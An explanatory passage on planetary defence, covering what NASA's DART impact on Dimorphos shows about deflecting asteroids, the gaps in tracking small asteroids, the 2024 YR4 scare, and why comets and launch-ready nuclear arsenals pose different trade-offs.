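In September 2022, NASA tested a way to deflect asteroids without nuclear weapons. Its DART spacecraft, which weighed a little under 600 kg, crashed into Dimorphos at about 6 km per second. Dimorphos is about 150 m wide and orbits a larger asteroid, Didymos, so astronomers could measure the effect by timing its orbit. Neither asteroid was a threat to the Earth. The orbit took 11 hours 55 minutes before the crash and about 32 minutes less afterwards. A change of 73 seconds would have counted as a success. Debris flying off the surface pushed Dimorphos much harder than the spacecraft itself did.

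The change in speed was still under 3 mm per second, which adds up to about 85 km in a year. For an asteroid going round the Sun, the shift builds up around three times as fast, because the new orbit also takes a slightly different time to complete. At roughly 250 km a year, an asteroid of that size would take about 25 years to shift by the Earth's radius. An asteroid 1 km wide has about 300 times the volume, so the same impact would take thousands of years to move it as far.

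DART is therefore good evidence that we could protect a city, given enough warning, but much weaker evidence that we could stop an asteroid large enough to threaten civilisation. It hardly justifies raising Newberry's estimate of 1 in 20 for kilometre-sized asteroids, since deflecting one might take many much heavier spacecraft or nuclear explosives. The method's limited power also makes it a poor weapon. Sagan and Ostro warned about every kind of deflection, but their warning applies most strongly to nuclear devices kept ready for launch and only very weakly to a test like DART.

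### Smaller asteroids and comets

Most of the remaining work concerns asteroids that could destroy a city or a region. Surveys have found fewer than half of those 140 m or wider, and the Asteroid Institute's *Annual Progress Report* (2024) estimates that astronomers are tracking only 1% of those between 44 and 140 m, a size range that includes the Tunguska object. Chapman predicted in 2004 that once astronomers reached the Spaceguard goal, nearly half of the remaining hazard would come from objects 70 to 600 m wide.

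Defence against these depends mostly on finding the asteroid early. With less than a year's notice, no one could do much to prevent an impact, according to Darden Ideas to Action, and even an evacuation takes a long time to organise. The asteroid 2024 YR4, for example, briefly had a 3% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, and it was about to move out of view until 2028, according to Astronomy (2025). If astronomers hadn't ruled out an impact before then, engineers would have had to start designing a mission without knowing whether they needed one, or wait and have only four years left.

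The tens of thousands of commercial satellites planned for low orbits could also make asteroids harder to find by interfering with telescopes. When Apollo Surveys asked asteroid and comet specialists about these satellites, 74% of the 34 who answered were at least moderately concerned.

This is a case for ordinary disaster prevention, like building flood defences. It has little to do with human extinction and doesn't depend on any assumption about the value of future generations.

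For anyone concerned with the largest impacts, the case for funding work on comets is stronger than for asteroids, but there is less work to fund. Newberry follows Ord in putting the risk from comets at about 1 in 120,000 per century, the same as the risk from undiscovered asteroids. NASA's 2003 figures imply a much lower risk, about 1 in 1.6 million. Even if Ord is right, searching for comets would cost far more per life saved than searching for asteroids, because comets are much harder to find. Sagan and Ostro thought that detectors stationed far from the Sun might one day give ample warning.

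Sagan and Ostro's advice to wait for a threat before building a defence doesn't currently work for long-period comets, which are usually detected only months before a possible impact. Lubin and Cohen's plan for stopping one with six months' notice depends on the kind of launch-ready fleet that Sagan and Ostro considered more dangerous than the comets. Because the natural risk is so low, a ready arsenal would have to be extraordinarily safe to be worth having, and no government has shown that it could keep one that safe for a hundred years.
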